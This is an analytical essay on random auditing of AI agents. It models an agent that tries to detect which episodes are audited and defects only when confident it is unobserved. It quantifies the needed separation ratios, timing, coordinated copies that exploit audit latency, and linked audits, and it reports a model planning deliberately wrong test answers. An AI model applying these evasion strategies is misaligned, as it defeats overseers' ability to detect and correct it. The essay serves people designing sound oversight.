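# How well an AI agent must separate audited from unaudited episodes to beat random sampling

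## Audits by sampling, and an agent that tries to tell when it is sampled

Random auditing is a method of supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, such as writing and running code or dealing with a company's customers. Overseers carefully evaluate a small random sample of the agent's work and infer from it how the agent behaves in the rest. The method needs no access to the agent's inner workings, which makes it attractive for systems that nobody can inspect directly. But it requires that the agent cannot tell which work the overseers will evaluate. An agent that could always tell would be able to pass every audit while behaving however it liked in the rest of its work.

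Most agents presumably have some knowledge of which episodes are audited, but not perfect knowledge. How much an agent must know for this to help it depends on how often overseers audit, how many times the agent must misbehave to get what it wants, and how long it can wait.

An episode is one self-contained task or interaction in which the agent may behave well or misbehave. A defection is a deliberate act by the agent that its overseers would reject if they saw it, so honest mistakes do not count. An audit is a careful evaluation of one episode, and we assume it reveals any defection in that episode. Overseers miss some defections in real audits, but that is a separate problem that better sampling will not solve. The audit rate, *a*, is the share of episodes that overseers audit.

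### Why overseers sample

Companies audit only a sample of episodes because auditing them all would take too much of people's time. Paul Christiano, an early researcher on the problem, said in an interview with Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, that a person may take several hours to properly evaluate something the machine decided in one second. If an agent completes 1,000 episodes a day and a proper audit takes two hours, auditing every episode would occupy 250 people full time, and the company might as well have them do the agent's work instead. Auditing 2 per cent of the episodes would occupy five people.

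Even light supervision is a burden at this scale. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, long had to choose between approving its actions at frequent intervals and giving it full access with little oversight. OpenAI then added a mode in which a second agent reviews the actions that need approval, and sessions now stop for a human roughly 200 times less often. This mode replaces most human review with cheaper review by an agent. Overseers can combine it with sampling, which keeps the human reviewer but uses them only occasionally.

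### Christiano's coin

Christiano worked out the sampling idea in a series of blog posts while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. By September 2016 the idea was called "counterfactual human oversight" and had been recommended for a $50,000 grant. *Human in counterfactual loop*, one of these posts, on Arbital, describes an autonomous system that flips a biased coin each time it needs human feedback. He suggests a 0.001 per cent chance of heads, or one decision in 100,000. The system consults a human only on heads, and the answer may arrive long after the decision. In both cases the system predicts what the human would say if asked, and acts on the prediction.

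The probability of human review stays above zero because a person who steps in too rarely forgets how to do the job, and because the system needs some examples of human judgement to learn from. Neither requires much contact with each machine. Christiano imagined one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines while carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or a month.

All this assumes that the system cannot foresee the coin flip. If it could foresee tails, the human's opinion would concern an event that the system knew would not happen, and nobody would ever check the prediction. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, states the condition more exactly. Overseers label a random subset of the cases that the system meets in use, and they decide whether a case belongs to the subset only after the system has acted on it. As long as the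 system cannot predict the draw, it cannot notice any difference between labelled and unlabelled cases, so good behaviour on the labelled cases has to carry over to the unlabelled ones.

Christiano thought most applications would not need a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick the cases, and wrote that he would be surprised if researchers ever had to use one. *Blindfold* (2026), a paper on hiding the audit draw from language-model agents, gives some reason to take the generator more seriously. In one of its simulations, the chance of an audit varied with the agent's own history. When a fixed rule or a schedule published in advance determined the draws, the agent could always tell whether it was being audited, and the auditors' statistical bound on its behaviour never covered the true value. When the schedule kept the same probabilities but was generated from a secret key,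 the bound held every time. The simulation does not show how hard a real agent would look for the schedule.

A more important limit is that the posts concern a system that learns from the sampled judgements, and are much less useful for one with aims of its own. Christiano conceded that a flexible system that wanted to cut the human out would find many opportunities, and that the coin does not fundamentally change this. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, lists the same gap among the problems that random selection leaves unsolved: training may produce a model that pursues something other than a good result in the current episode. Such a model can look exactly like the intended one in every episode the overseers sample.

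An unpredictable draw still gives the overseers an unbiased estimate of the agent's average behaviour. Whether the average is enough depends on the stakes. Christiano later described the favourable case in *low stakes alignment*, where no small number of decisions matters much and overseers have time to collect data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. He requires the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to be at most on the order of *ρk*√*T*, where *ρ* is the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the total number of decisions. The loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. But the bound is useful only if *ρk*, the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. The low-stakes case excludes an agent that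 can do lasting harm with ten or twenty defections, and it then matters a great deal whether the agent can choose the right episodes in which to defect.

### The agent under study

The agent considered from here on estimates whether the overseers will audit each episode, using whatever it can observe. If it expects an audit or is unsure, it behaves well. If it is confident that there will be no audit, it may defect, but not necessarily every time.

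This is an assumption for analysis, not a finding about current systems. It gives the overseer a hard opponent, one that never defects carelessly. It also does not require the agent to have desires or a mind. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that it is enough for a system to behave as if it reasoned strategically. They describe an experiment in which researchers wanted to prevent digital organisms from replicating fast and checked for this during particular episodes. Without any planning, the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all episodes except those.

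The evidence on language models is suggestive but partial. Kovařík and colleagues quote the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a staged test whose documentation said that a high biology score would prevent the model's release. The model planned some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted correct ones. This single transcript illustrates the half of the rule that says to behave well if you suspect an audit. As of 2025, the researchers knew of AI systems deceiving only in simulated settings.

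Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, claims that frontier models have already developed behaviour that switches when they detect an evaluation, without anyone building it in. His definition has three parts: something that detects the evaluation, a concealed change of behaviour in response, and a resulting gap between evaluated and ordinary performance. The claim has some support by that definition, but the experiments he relies on most gave the models cues about training or oversight in the prompt. An agent that had to find the cues itself, and defected only after finding them, would have to do more, and Ferrara's cases do not establish that such an agent exists.

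### Three practices that share a name

People use "audit" for at least three practices. These differ in what the agent can observe, and so in how accurately it can estimate whether an episode is audited.

Under upfront testing, the overseers use their whole testing budget before release. The tests then share features that no real episode has, which might include an early date, the absence of real users, or tools that have no real effect. One reliable clue is enough to tell all the tests from all the real episodes, and an agent that correctly concludes it has been released knows that no tests remain. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected the test bench on which laboratories measured emissions and changed the engine's settings during the test, while the same cars emitted far more on the road. As Ferrara recounts, a West Virginia University study exposed the discrepancy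 by measuring emissions on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in 2015.

Overseers can instead mix staged tests, which are artificial episodes built for evaluation, into ordinary use. The agent can then no longer use timing to identify a test, because one can arrive on any day. But the content is still artificial, and the agent can look for mistakes in it, such as a company with no history or a temptation that is too convenient. It has to judge each test separately, and may recognise the poorly built ones but miss the good ones. Anthropic uses "audit" for work with broadly similar staged scenarios, and cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises the situation as an evaluation. It also warns that the frequencies it found are only a rough guide, because its search deliberately looked for interesting failures.

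In the remaining practice, which Christiano described, overseers pick real episodes at random. The content of such an episode cannot reveal the audit, because the episode came from ordinary use. If the overseers also wait to pick until after the agent has acted (an after-the-fact audit), the agent has no selection to detect when it acts. It may still guess which episodes are safe from audit, but its guesses will be right no more often than chance.

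Clues return if the draw happens earlier and changes something the agent can observe. For instance, an audit might require extra logging or a question asked mid-task. *Blindfold* describes a countermeasure: the system shows an audit-like prompt at the same rate in every episode, selected or not, and silently evaluates the selected episodes. The agent therefore can't use the prompts to infer which episodes are audited.

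The definitions that follow fit all of these practices. For upfront testing and staged tests, the "audited" episodes are simply the tests.

### What a signal is worth

In the following example, whose counts are invented, the overseers audit 20 of 1,000 episodes, so *a* is 2 per cent. The agent has some signal of which episodes are audited, but it is far from perfect.

| | Agent is confident that the episode is unaudited | Agent is unsure or suspects an audit | Total |
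|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited episodes | 490 | 490 | 980 |
| Audited episodes | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| All episodes | 492 | 508 | 1,000 |

The recognition rate, *u*, is the share of unaudited episodes that the agent confidently judges to be unaudited. In the table it is 490 out of 980, or 50 per cent. The misread rate, *m*, is the share of audited episodes that the agent confidently but wrongly judges to be unaudited. It is 2 out of 20, or 10 per cent. The separation ratio, *R*, is *u* divided by *m*, which here is 5. A ratio of 1 means that the agent is as likely to confidently judge an audited episode to be unaudited as it is an unaudited one, so the judgement does not help it distinguish them. If the agent never misreads an audited episode, *R* has no upper limit.

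The misread rate is hard to estimate in practice because it rests on so few episodes. If the agent had misread one audited episode instead of two, *R* would be 10, and if it had misread three, *R* would be about 3.3.

Researchers who measure whether models can recognise an evaluation often publish a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that the agent rates a randomly chosen unaudited episode as more likely to be unaudited than a randomly chosen audited one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the agent in the table has only the two levels of confidence shown, it rates the unaudited episode higher in 45 per cent of such pairs and rates the two equally in 50 per cent, so its AUROC is 0.45 + 0.50/2 = 0.70.

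The AUROC does not determine the separation ratio, so two agents with the same published AUROC can pose very different risks to an overseer. Suppose a second agent is confident about only 392 of the 980 unaudited episodes and none of the 20 audited ones. Its AUROC is also 0.70, but it can defect in all 392 episodes without being audited, whereas the agent in the table would be audited twice if it defected wherever it was confident.

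An agent with no signal picks episodes blindly, so each of its defections has a 2 per cent chance, or one in 50, of being audited. When the agent in the table defects in an episode it is confident about, the chance is 2 in 492, or one in 246. If both agents accept a risk of just under 10 per cent that an audit catches them at least once, the agent with no signal can defect 5 times and the agent in the table about 25 times.

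So a fairly poor signal can help an agent a good deal, but one with an excellent separation ratio can be useless if the agent needs many defections soon. An agent that is confident about only one unaudited episode in a thousand must pass up nearly every opportunity, and an agent that guesses will finish long before it. The question is therefore how large *u* must be, and how small *m*, for the signal to let an agent defect more often than a guessing agent at the same risk, given the audit rate, the number of defections needed and the time available.

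## An agent that cannot tell: a 2 per cent random audit

An agent can get away with a certain number of defections by picking episodes blindly, and a signal is worth having only if it improves on that. Suppose the overseers audit each episode with probability *a*, independently of all the others, and the agent has no idea which ones they pick, as under an after-the-fact audit. Each defection escapes with probability 1 − *a*. Because the draws are independent, the chance that all *N* defections escape is

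*S* = (1 − *a*)ᴺ

If overseers audit 2 per cent of episodes at random and an agent needs 20 defections to cause a catastrophe, the chance that they audit none of the 20, *S*, is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. They therefore have about a 0.33 chance of auditing at least one. At the same audit rate, this chance is very different for other values of *N*, the number of defections needed.

| Defections needed (*N*) | Survival probability (*S*) | Chance that overseers audit at least one | Average number they audit if the agent carries on regardless |
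|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 86.7% | 2 |
| 1,000 | less than 2 in a billion | almost certain | 20 |

The guessing agent can therefore defect at most five times if it is to keep at least a 90 per cent chance of survival, since a sixth defection would lower that chance to 88.6 per cent. If it accepted an even chance, it could defect 34 times. If it kept defecting until an audit caught it, it would complete 49 defections on average.

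The formula doesn't include the total number of episodes or the time the agent takes. If audits give their results at once, the agent runs the same risk whether it makes its five defections in one morning or over a year. This freedom in timing is the guessing agent's main advantage over an agent that has a signal and must wait for episodes it is confident about.

Overseers can also use the formula to find the audit rate that lowers survival to an acceptable level. The rate is one minus the *N*th root of *S*. To hold survival to 10 per cent, they must audit 2.3 per cent of episodes if the agent needs 100 defections, 10.9 per cent if it needs 20, and 37 per cent if it needs five. For the company with 1,000 episodes a day and two-hour audits, that means about 6, 27 and 92 full-time auditors. If the agent needs only one defection, the company would need 225 auditors, nearly as many as it would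 need to audit every episode.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the overseers have audited a random 2 per cent of episodes and found no defections. If the agent had defected 149 times, the chance that the audits would miss every defection would be just under 5 per cent. So the overseers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it has defected at most 148 times.

This limit of 148 defections is the same whether the clean record covers a month or a year, but it is a smaller share of the episodes in a longer record. At 1,000 episodes a day, it is about 0.5 per cent of a month's episodes and 0.04 per cent of a year's. A longer clean record is therefore stronger evidence that the agent's average defection rate is low, but it is never good evidence that the agent has defected fewer than 20 times.

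### What decides how many defections the agent needs

*N* depends mostly on the agent's situation. An agent that handles a company's payments might want to divert $100,000. If it can send the whole sum in one transfer, it needs one defection and has a 98 per cent chance of escaping audit. If the company's bank refuses any transfer above $1,000, and the agent makes one transfer per episode, it needs 100 defections and its chance falls to 13 per cent, even though its aims and the audit rate are the same.

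Christiano's low-stakes case, where only average behaviour matters, is at the far end of this scale because serious harm takes a great many defections. For this case, *low stakes alignment* also requires that no AI system in the world can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

In a high-stakes case, a few acts are enough to do serious harm, such as deleting a company's only backups or copying a secret key. Christiano wrote that he started with the low-stakes half of the problem partly because he knew how to define it, but did not quite know how to formulate the catastrophes. The average number of defections that fall in the sample, *aN* (the audit rate times the number of defections), gives at least a rough scale. Random audits will very probably catch the agent when *aN* is well above 1 and miss it when *aN* is well below 1. At an audit rate of 2 per cent,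 *aN* reaches 1 at 50 defections, where the agent has a 36 per cent chance of escaping every audit.

However, an agent can still do harm when *N* is large. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. AI systems could still do great damage there if humans could not understand the pieces. Overseers would sample many of the defections but approve them.

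### Sampling, recognition and latency

Christiano's slow decline is a recognition failure, in which the overseers audit a defection but do not recognise it as one. The table above covers sampling failures, in which the overseers never audit any of the defections. There are also latency failures, in which the overseers pick a defection to audit and would recognise it, but finish the audit too late.

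Audit latency matters most when many copies of an agent run at the same time. Suppose 500 copies each defect once in the same minute. At a 2 per cent audit rate, the sample will include about ten of these defections, and the chance that it includes none is about 4 in 100,000. If each audit takes two hours and the copies need only one hour to do irreversible damage, the overseers will find out too late to prevent it, whereas instant audits would make this an easy case. The copies may not need to exchange messages, because any fact they can all observe, such as the date, can be the cue to act. Running one copy at a time, and waiting for each audit before starting the next episode, would solve the problem, but the agent would lose most of its usefulness.

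The formula can account for latency if *N* includes only the defections early enough for an audit to finish before the harm is complete. Suppose a single agent needs 20 defections and makes one every half hour for ten hours. If audits take two hours, the last four defections come too late for an audit to matter. Only the first 16 must escape audit, so the agent's chance of success rises from 67 to 72 per cent. If it makes all 20 within one hour, its chance is 100 per cent, whatever the audit rate.

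The type of failure also depends on the audit, since companies may have several. A five-minute review might correctly flag an action as suspicious and refer it to a team that needs two days to reach a conclusion. If the harm is complete by the next morning, the quick review worked and the slow one had a latency failure.

In a low-stakes case with random audits, only recognition failures remain a serious problem, because there are enough time and enough defections for the other two kinds of failure to correct themselves. A high-stakes case can involve any of the three kinds. For example, an agent might break into its company's servers in three actions that the best auditors would not recognise as an attack even if they examined every one, so raising the audit rate would not help.

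### Audits that miss some of what they examine

Recognition failures are easy to add to the formula if they happen at random. Let *q* be the probability that an audit recognises a defection when it examines one. A defection comes to light only if the overseers both sample it and recognise it, which has probability *aq*, so survival becomes

*S* = (1 − *aq*)ᴺ

If 2 per cent of episodes are audited and the audits recognise half of the defections they examine, the agent faces the same risk as if 1 per cent of episodes were audited perfectly. It can then defect 10 times with a 90 per cent chance of not being caught, compared with five times if the audits recognise every defection they examine. If they recognise only a quarter, it can defect 21 times.

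Better recognition and more sampling can substitute for each other. Suppose overseers audit a fifth of all episodes and recognise a quarter of the defections they examine, and the agent needs ten defections to succeed. It has a 60 per cent chance of escaping detection. Perfect recognition at the same audit rate would cut that to 11 per cent, and auditing every episode with the same imperfect recognition would cut it to 6 per cent. If this agent succeeds, both sampling and recognition have failed, since fixing either would probably have stopped it.

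This also affects how long each audit should take. Five auditors can do 20 two-hour audits a day or 40 one-hour audits. If they recognise every defection in two hours and 60 per cent in one hour, the shorter audits are better. They raise *aq* from 2 per cent to 2.4, and an agent that needs 20 defections has a 62 per cent chance of surviving instead of 67. The longer audits are better if auditors are more than twice as likely to recognise a defection in two hours as in one.

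But this assumes that each audit has an independent chance of recognising the defection. Auditors are more likely to have blind spots. Suppose they always recognise one kind of sabotage and never recognise another, and the agent picks one of the two at random and repeats it 100 times. On average the auditors recognise half of the sabotage they examine, so the formula with *q* at one half gives 37 per cent survival. The true figure is 57 per cent, because half the time the agent has picked the kind that auditors never recognise. If the agent knows which kind that is, its survival rate is 100 per cent. The formula therefore overstates the chance of catching the agent when auditors' mistakes are systematic, and auditors cannot tell from a clean record whether their mistakes are.

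### Inspection games

The problem of having too few inspections is much older than AI agents. Dresher (1962) analysed it for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side may try to reduce the chance that the sample reveals a violation. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the theory's later spread to insurance, accounting and environmental surveillance.

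*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes the basic game as one between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can work on only some of the days, the smuggler may attempt one illegal act, and the smuggler sees each inspection as it happens. In another version, the smuggler may act several times and the game continues after each catch. If the smuggler must use all of its attempts, the inspector should choose days uniformly at random, and the average number of catches is the number of inspections times the number of attempts, divided by the number of days. With 20 inspections and 20 attempts over 1,000 days, this is 0.4, the same as in the table above.

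Several features of the AI problem have counterparts in this literature. Ferguson and Melolidakis mention an earlier model in which one payoff can represent the probability of catching a smuggler who acts during an inspection, which is *q* in the previous formula. For latency, *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) uses a "critical time", the time within which inspectors must detect illegal activity for the agreement to serve its purpose.

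*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the game that most closely matches an agent that needs *N* defections. The game has *n* periods, *m* inspections and *k* intended violations, with at most one violation per period. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period, and the first detection ends the game, but the violator keeps what it has already gained. Violations can differ in value, so the model can cover a thief of nuclear material who gains most from the theft that completes a bomb.

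One of his examples has three periods, one inspection and two intended violations. The violator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if it is detected. The inspector loses whatever the violator gains. The table shows the violator's payoff over the whole game for each combination of first-period choices, if both sides play well afterwards.

| First period | Violator obeys the rules | Violator breaks the rules |
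|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | 2 | −1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 1/3 | 4/3 |

If the inspector uses the only inspection in the first period while the violator obeys, the violator can break the rules freely in both remaining periods and gains 2. If the inspector inspects while the violator breaks the rules, the violator loses 1 and the game ends. If the inspector does not inspect in the first period, two periods and one inspection remain, which is worth 1/3 to the violator. If the violator broke the rules in that first period, it also gained 1, for a total of 4/3.

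The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. The violator's expected payoff is then 2 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 3/4 from obeying and −1 × 1/4 + 4/3 × 3/4 = 3/4 from breaking the rules, so neither choice is better. By the same reasoning, the violator should break the rules in the first period with probability 5/12. Over the whole game, the inspector uses the inspection in the first, second and third periods with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The probability is highest in the last period because an inspection there leaves no later periods when the violator can break the rules without being inspected.

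The schedule is not uniform because detection carries a penalty. If detection only ends the game, von Stengel shows that the inspector should make every set of *m* periods equally likely, which is ordinary random sampling. That version of the game is arguably closer to the case of an AI agent that overseers shut down or retrain once they catch it.

More surprisingly, he finds that the best inspection schedule does not depend on *k*. The inspector does not need to know how many violations the other side intends, or whether some have already succeeded. This helps overseers of AI agents, who will rarely know *N* either. The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. The damage the inspector should expect still depends on *k*.

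The inspector in these games has a fixed number of inspections, and the violator can count them. Maschler's *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966) lets the inspector announce a randomised strategy in advance. Von Stengel extends this to several violations and finds that the violator then obeys the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them in every later period, up to the number of violations it intends. In the example above, the violator gains 2 if the inspection comes in the first period, 1 if it comes in the second and nothing if it comes in the third. Its average gain is again 3/4, but now the inspector never catches it.

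The same would happen to overseers who audit exactly 20 of 1,000 episodes, chosen uniformly at random, if the agent could see when each audit took place. An agent that needs 20 defections can behave well until the twentieth audit has passed. There is a 66.5 per cent chance that at least 20 episodes remain, in which case it can defect 20 times without risk. If fewer remain, it doesn't defect at all. An agent that guesses against independent 2 per cent draws has a similar chance of success, 66.8 per cent, but the overseers would catch it whenever it failed, whereas they never catch the agent that waits. Upfront testing is the extreme form of such a quota, because all the audits come first.

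Independent draws avoid this problem because the audits never run out, and past audits contain no information about future ones. Von Stengel suggests a similar extension of his model, in which a treaty would set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number.

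## An agent with an imperfect signal: the same audit over many episodes

When episodes are drawn for audit independently, the agent can't predict the next audit by counting past ones, but an audit may still leave traces before the agent acts. Audited episodes might run slightly slower, or their logs might contain an extra field. Such a clue will sometimes be wrong, and the more times the agent needs to defect, the more chances it has to be misled. The figures below for how good the clue must be come from the formulas and invented examples, not from measurements of any system.

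### The threshold

Let *r* be the chance that overseers audit an episode which the agent is confident they will not audit. Audited episodes that the agent misreads make up a share *am* of all episodes, and unaudited episodes that it recognises make up a share (1 − *a*)*u*. So

*r* = *am* / (*am* + (1 − *a*)*u*) = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*R*)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *m* gives the second form, which leaves only the separation ratio *R*. In the earlier example *a* was 2 per cent and *R* was 5, so *r* is 0.02/4.92, or one in 246, as before.

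Suppose for now that the agent's mistakes are independent of each other. All *N* defections then escape with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For this to be at least *S*, each defection must escape with a probability of at least *s*, the *N*th root of *S*. Setting 1 − *r* equal to *s* and solving for *R* gives the threshold:

*R* ≥ [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

If the agent needs 20 defections and wants a 90 per cent chance of survival, *s* is 0.99475 and *s*/(1 − *s*) is about 189. At a 2 per cent audit rate, *a*/(1 − *a*) is 0.0204, so *R* must be at least 3.9. When *N* is large, 1 − *s* is very close to ln(1/*S*)/*N*, and the threshold simplifies to

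*R* ≈ *aN* / ((1 − *a*) ln(1/*S*))

The table gives the exact threshold at a 2 per cent audit rate for three levels of caution.

| Defections needed (*N*) | *R* for 50% survival | *R* for 90% survival | *R* for 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 3.9 | 41 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 19 | 203 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 194 | 2,031 |

Where the figure is below 1, the agent needs no signal, because guessing already gives it the chance it wants. The other figures in the table rise almost exactly in proportion to *N*. At 90 per cent survival, an agent gets about five defections for each unit of *R*: five if it guesses, 25 if *R* is 5, and 51 if *R* is 10.

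The less risk an agent accepts, the better its signal must be. An agent that needs 20 defections can ignore its signal if it accepts an even chance of survival, but it needs a signal with *R* of 41 if it insists on a 99 per cent chance. Overseers seldom know how much risk an agent would accept, so they cannot read a single safe value of *R* from the table.

### Waiting for enough opportunities

The agent must also find enough opportunities. If it has *T* episodes in which to act, at least *N* of them must look unaudited:

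*T* × [(1 − *a*)*u* + *am*] ≥ *N*

The term *am* is tiny for any useful signal, so *u* must be at least about *N*/((1 − *a*)*T*). An agent that needs 1,000 defections must recognise about half of all unaudited episodes if it has 2,000 episodes in total, but only one in a thousand if it can wait for a million.

An agent that waits can overlook nearly every opportunity to defect, but it also faces more audits and so must misread a smaller share of them. If it defects in every episode it is confident is unaudited, it can misread only ln(1/*S*) audits on average over the whole period, which is about 0.1 for 90 per cent survival. This limit is almost the same for any *N*. Among 2,000 episodes there are about 40 audits, so *m*, the share misread, can be at most 0.26 per cent. Among a million there are about 20,000, and *m* can be at most five in a million.

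To turn these two requirements into an AUROC, we need to assume how the signal is distributed. The usual textbook assumption is that the agent gives each episode a score, and that scores are normally distributed with the same variance for audited and unaudited episodes but a higher mean for unaudited ones. The agent is confident whenever the score exceeds a cut-off it chooses.

For 1,000 defections in 2,000 episodes at 90 per cent survival, the calculation has four steps:

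1. The agent must be confident about half of all episodes. With *R* at 194, this means that *u* is 51.0 per cent and *m* is 51.0/194, or 0.26 per cent.
2. If 51.0 per cent of unaudited scores exceed the cut-off, it lies 0.03 standard deviations below their mean. If 0.26 per cent of audited scores exceed it, it lies 2.79 standard deviations above theirs.
3. The two means are therefore 2.82 standard deviations apart.
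4. The difference between a random unaudited score and a random audited one has a mean of 2.82 and a standard deviation of √2. It is positive with probability Φ(2.82/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is the AUROC, and it is about 0.98.

The same steps give the AUROC needed for other combinations, again at a 2 per cent audit rate and 90 per cent survival. The times assume 1,000 episodes a day.

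| Defections needed (*N*) | 2,000 episodes (2 days) | 20,000 episodes (20 days) | 1,000,000 episodes (2.7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.630 | 0.606 | 0.585 |
| 100 | 0.793 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| 1,000 | 0.977 | 0.902 | 0.825 |

Waiting longer helps most when the agent needs many defections. For 1,000 defections, waiting 20 days instead of two lowers the required AUROC from nearly perfect to good. For 20 defections, an agent with only two days needs an AUROC of just 0.63, which is poor by most standards. Overseers would be wrong to dismiss a signal this close to guessing if 20 defections could do serious harm.

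The last column depends heavily on the assumed shape, because it describes scores so extreme that an audited episode reaches them about five times in a million. A few thousand test episodes would be too few to check this. Under the equal-variance assumption, *R* keeps growing as the agent raises its cut-off, so waiting always increases safety. If the scores of unaudited episodes vary less than those of audited ones, *R* eventually falls, and the episodes that look most clearly unaudited are mostly audits. This might happen if the people who build staged tests work hardest on making them look real. If the scores of unaudited episodes vary more, waiting helps even more than in the table.

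### Two signals that AUROC ranks in the wrong order

With signals of other shapes, the agent with the higher AUROC may be the less dangerous one. Suppose one agent's signal has only two values. In ten of every eleven unaudited episodes and one of every eleven audited ones, the signal makes the agent confident that there will be no audit. In only 1 per cent of unaudited episodes, another agent sees a conclusive sign that there will be no audit. It has no information about the rest.

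| | Two-valued signal | Rare but certain sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition rate (*u*) | 90.9% | 1% |
| Misread rate (*m*) | 9.1% | 0 |
| Separation ratio (*R*) | 10 | no upper limit |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.505 |
| Defections in a million episodes at 90% survival | 51 | about 9,800 |

The first agent has a high AUROC and is more dangerous at first than the second, whose AUROC is close to chance. The first can finish its 51 defections within an hour or two, while the second waits about 100 episodes on average between opportunities. After a little more than five days, the second agent becomes more dangerous. The first cannot use the extra time because its signal has no higher level of confidence to wait for.

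A graph of *u* against *m*, with one point for each cut-off the agent could choose, makes the reason clearer. The AUROC is the area under this curve. *R* is the slope of the line from the origin to the point the agent uses. An agent that needs many defections uses a point near the left edge, where *m* is close to zero, and that part of the curve adds almost nothing to the area.

*Blindfold* contains a general version of this point. One signal is at most as useful as another for every purpose only if its curve is nowhere better than the other's. The two curves in the example cross, so neither signal is safer for the overseers in general. *Blindfold*'s main measure of leakage, which for signals like these is *u* − *m*, is 0.82 for the first and 0.01 for the second. This ranking is right for the paper's question of how far an agent can distort the overseers' estimate of its average behaviour.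 The first agent can distort it by up to 80 percentage points and the second by about one. But a one-point distortion can conceal 9,800 defections in a million episodes, and in a high-stakes case the overseers care about those defections, not the average.

For their measurements to be useful here, researchers would have to report the left edge of the ROC curve, which shows what share of unaudited episodes a model can recognise while mistaking only, say, one audited episode in a thousand for an unaudited one. Measuring this takes thousands of audited episodes, whereas a few hundred are often enough for a stable AUROC.

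### Mistakes that come together

An agent that misreads one audit is often more likely to misread the next, but the threshold assumes that these errors are independent. For example, an agent might have concluded that audited episodes always have an extra field in their logs. It will recognise every audit if it is right, but if the field has nothing to do with audits, it will misread them all in the same way.

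Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the agent's clue is perfect and a 5 per cent chance that it is useless. The agent then has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 defections, because it always survives if the clue is perfect and almost never does if the clue is useless. Averaged over both cases, each defection has a 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent, chance of being audited. If mistakes were independent, the agent would survive all 1,000 defections with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

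An average risk of 0.1 per cent corresponds to an *R* of about 20. By the threshold formula, such an agent could make only 105 defections at 90 per cent survival, but with linked mistakes it can make any number. The formula understates the number whenever mistakes are linked, because the average of (1 − *r*)ᴺ over the possible cases is never lower than the value at the average *r*. The size of the error depends on how cautious the agent is. If this agent insisted on 99 per cent survival, it could make 11 defections with linked mistakes and 10 with independent ones, because it could not accept the 5 per cent chance that its clue was worthless.

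Overseers can make linked mistakes less useful to an agent by auditing in several unrelated ways. Suppose they replace the single audit procedure with ten, each covering a random 0.2 per cent of episodes, and the agent has an independent 95 per cent chance of recognising each one perfectly. Its chance of surviving 1,000 defections falls from 95 to 64 per cent, although the overseers audit no more episodes. Ten procedures take more work to design than one, and they help only if they don't share a flaw, such as one in a common logging system.

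The audits can also be linked. If overseers audit every episode on one randomly chosen day in 50, the audit rate is still 2 per cent, but an agent that guesses and makes all 20 of its defections in a single day has a 98 per cent chance of escaping, compared with 67 per cent when overseers select each episode independently. An agent with an imperfect signal gains even more, because if it recognises one audit in the morning, it can infer that every other episode that day is audited too.

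*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) examines the same weakness in physical security. A defender guards targets at random, and an attacker knows the probabilities. Earlier models mostly assumed that the attacker could not see whether any target was actually guarded. In this model, the attacker may learn whether one particular target is guarded that day, perhaps by watching it or from an insider.

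Their example has four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if the target has a guard and loses 2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 with a guard and loses 1 without. If nothing leaks, the defender does best to guard each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-third of the time. The defender then averages zero whichever target the attacker strikes. The table shows what happens if the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard.

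| How the defender places the guards | Share of time that targets 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a guard | Defender's result without the leak | Defender's result with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| A mixture of all six possible pairs | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −8/9 |
| Always target 1, plus one of the others | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

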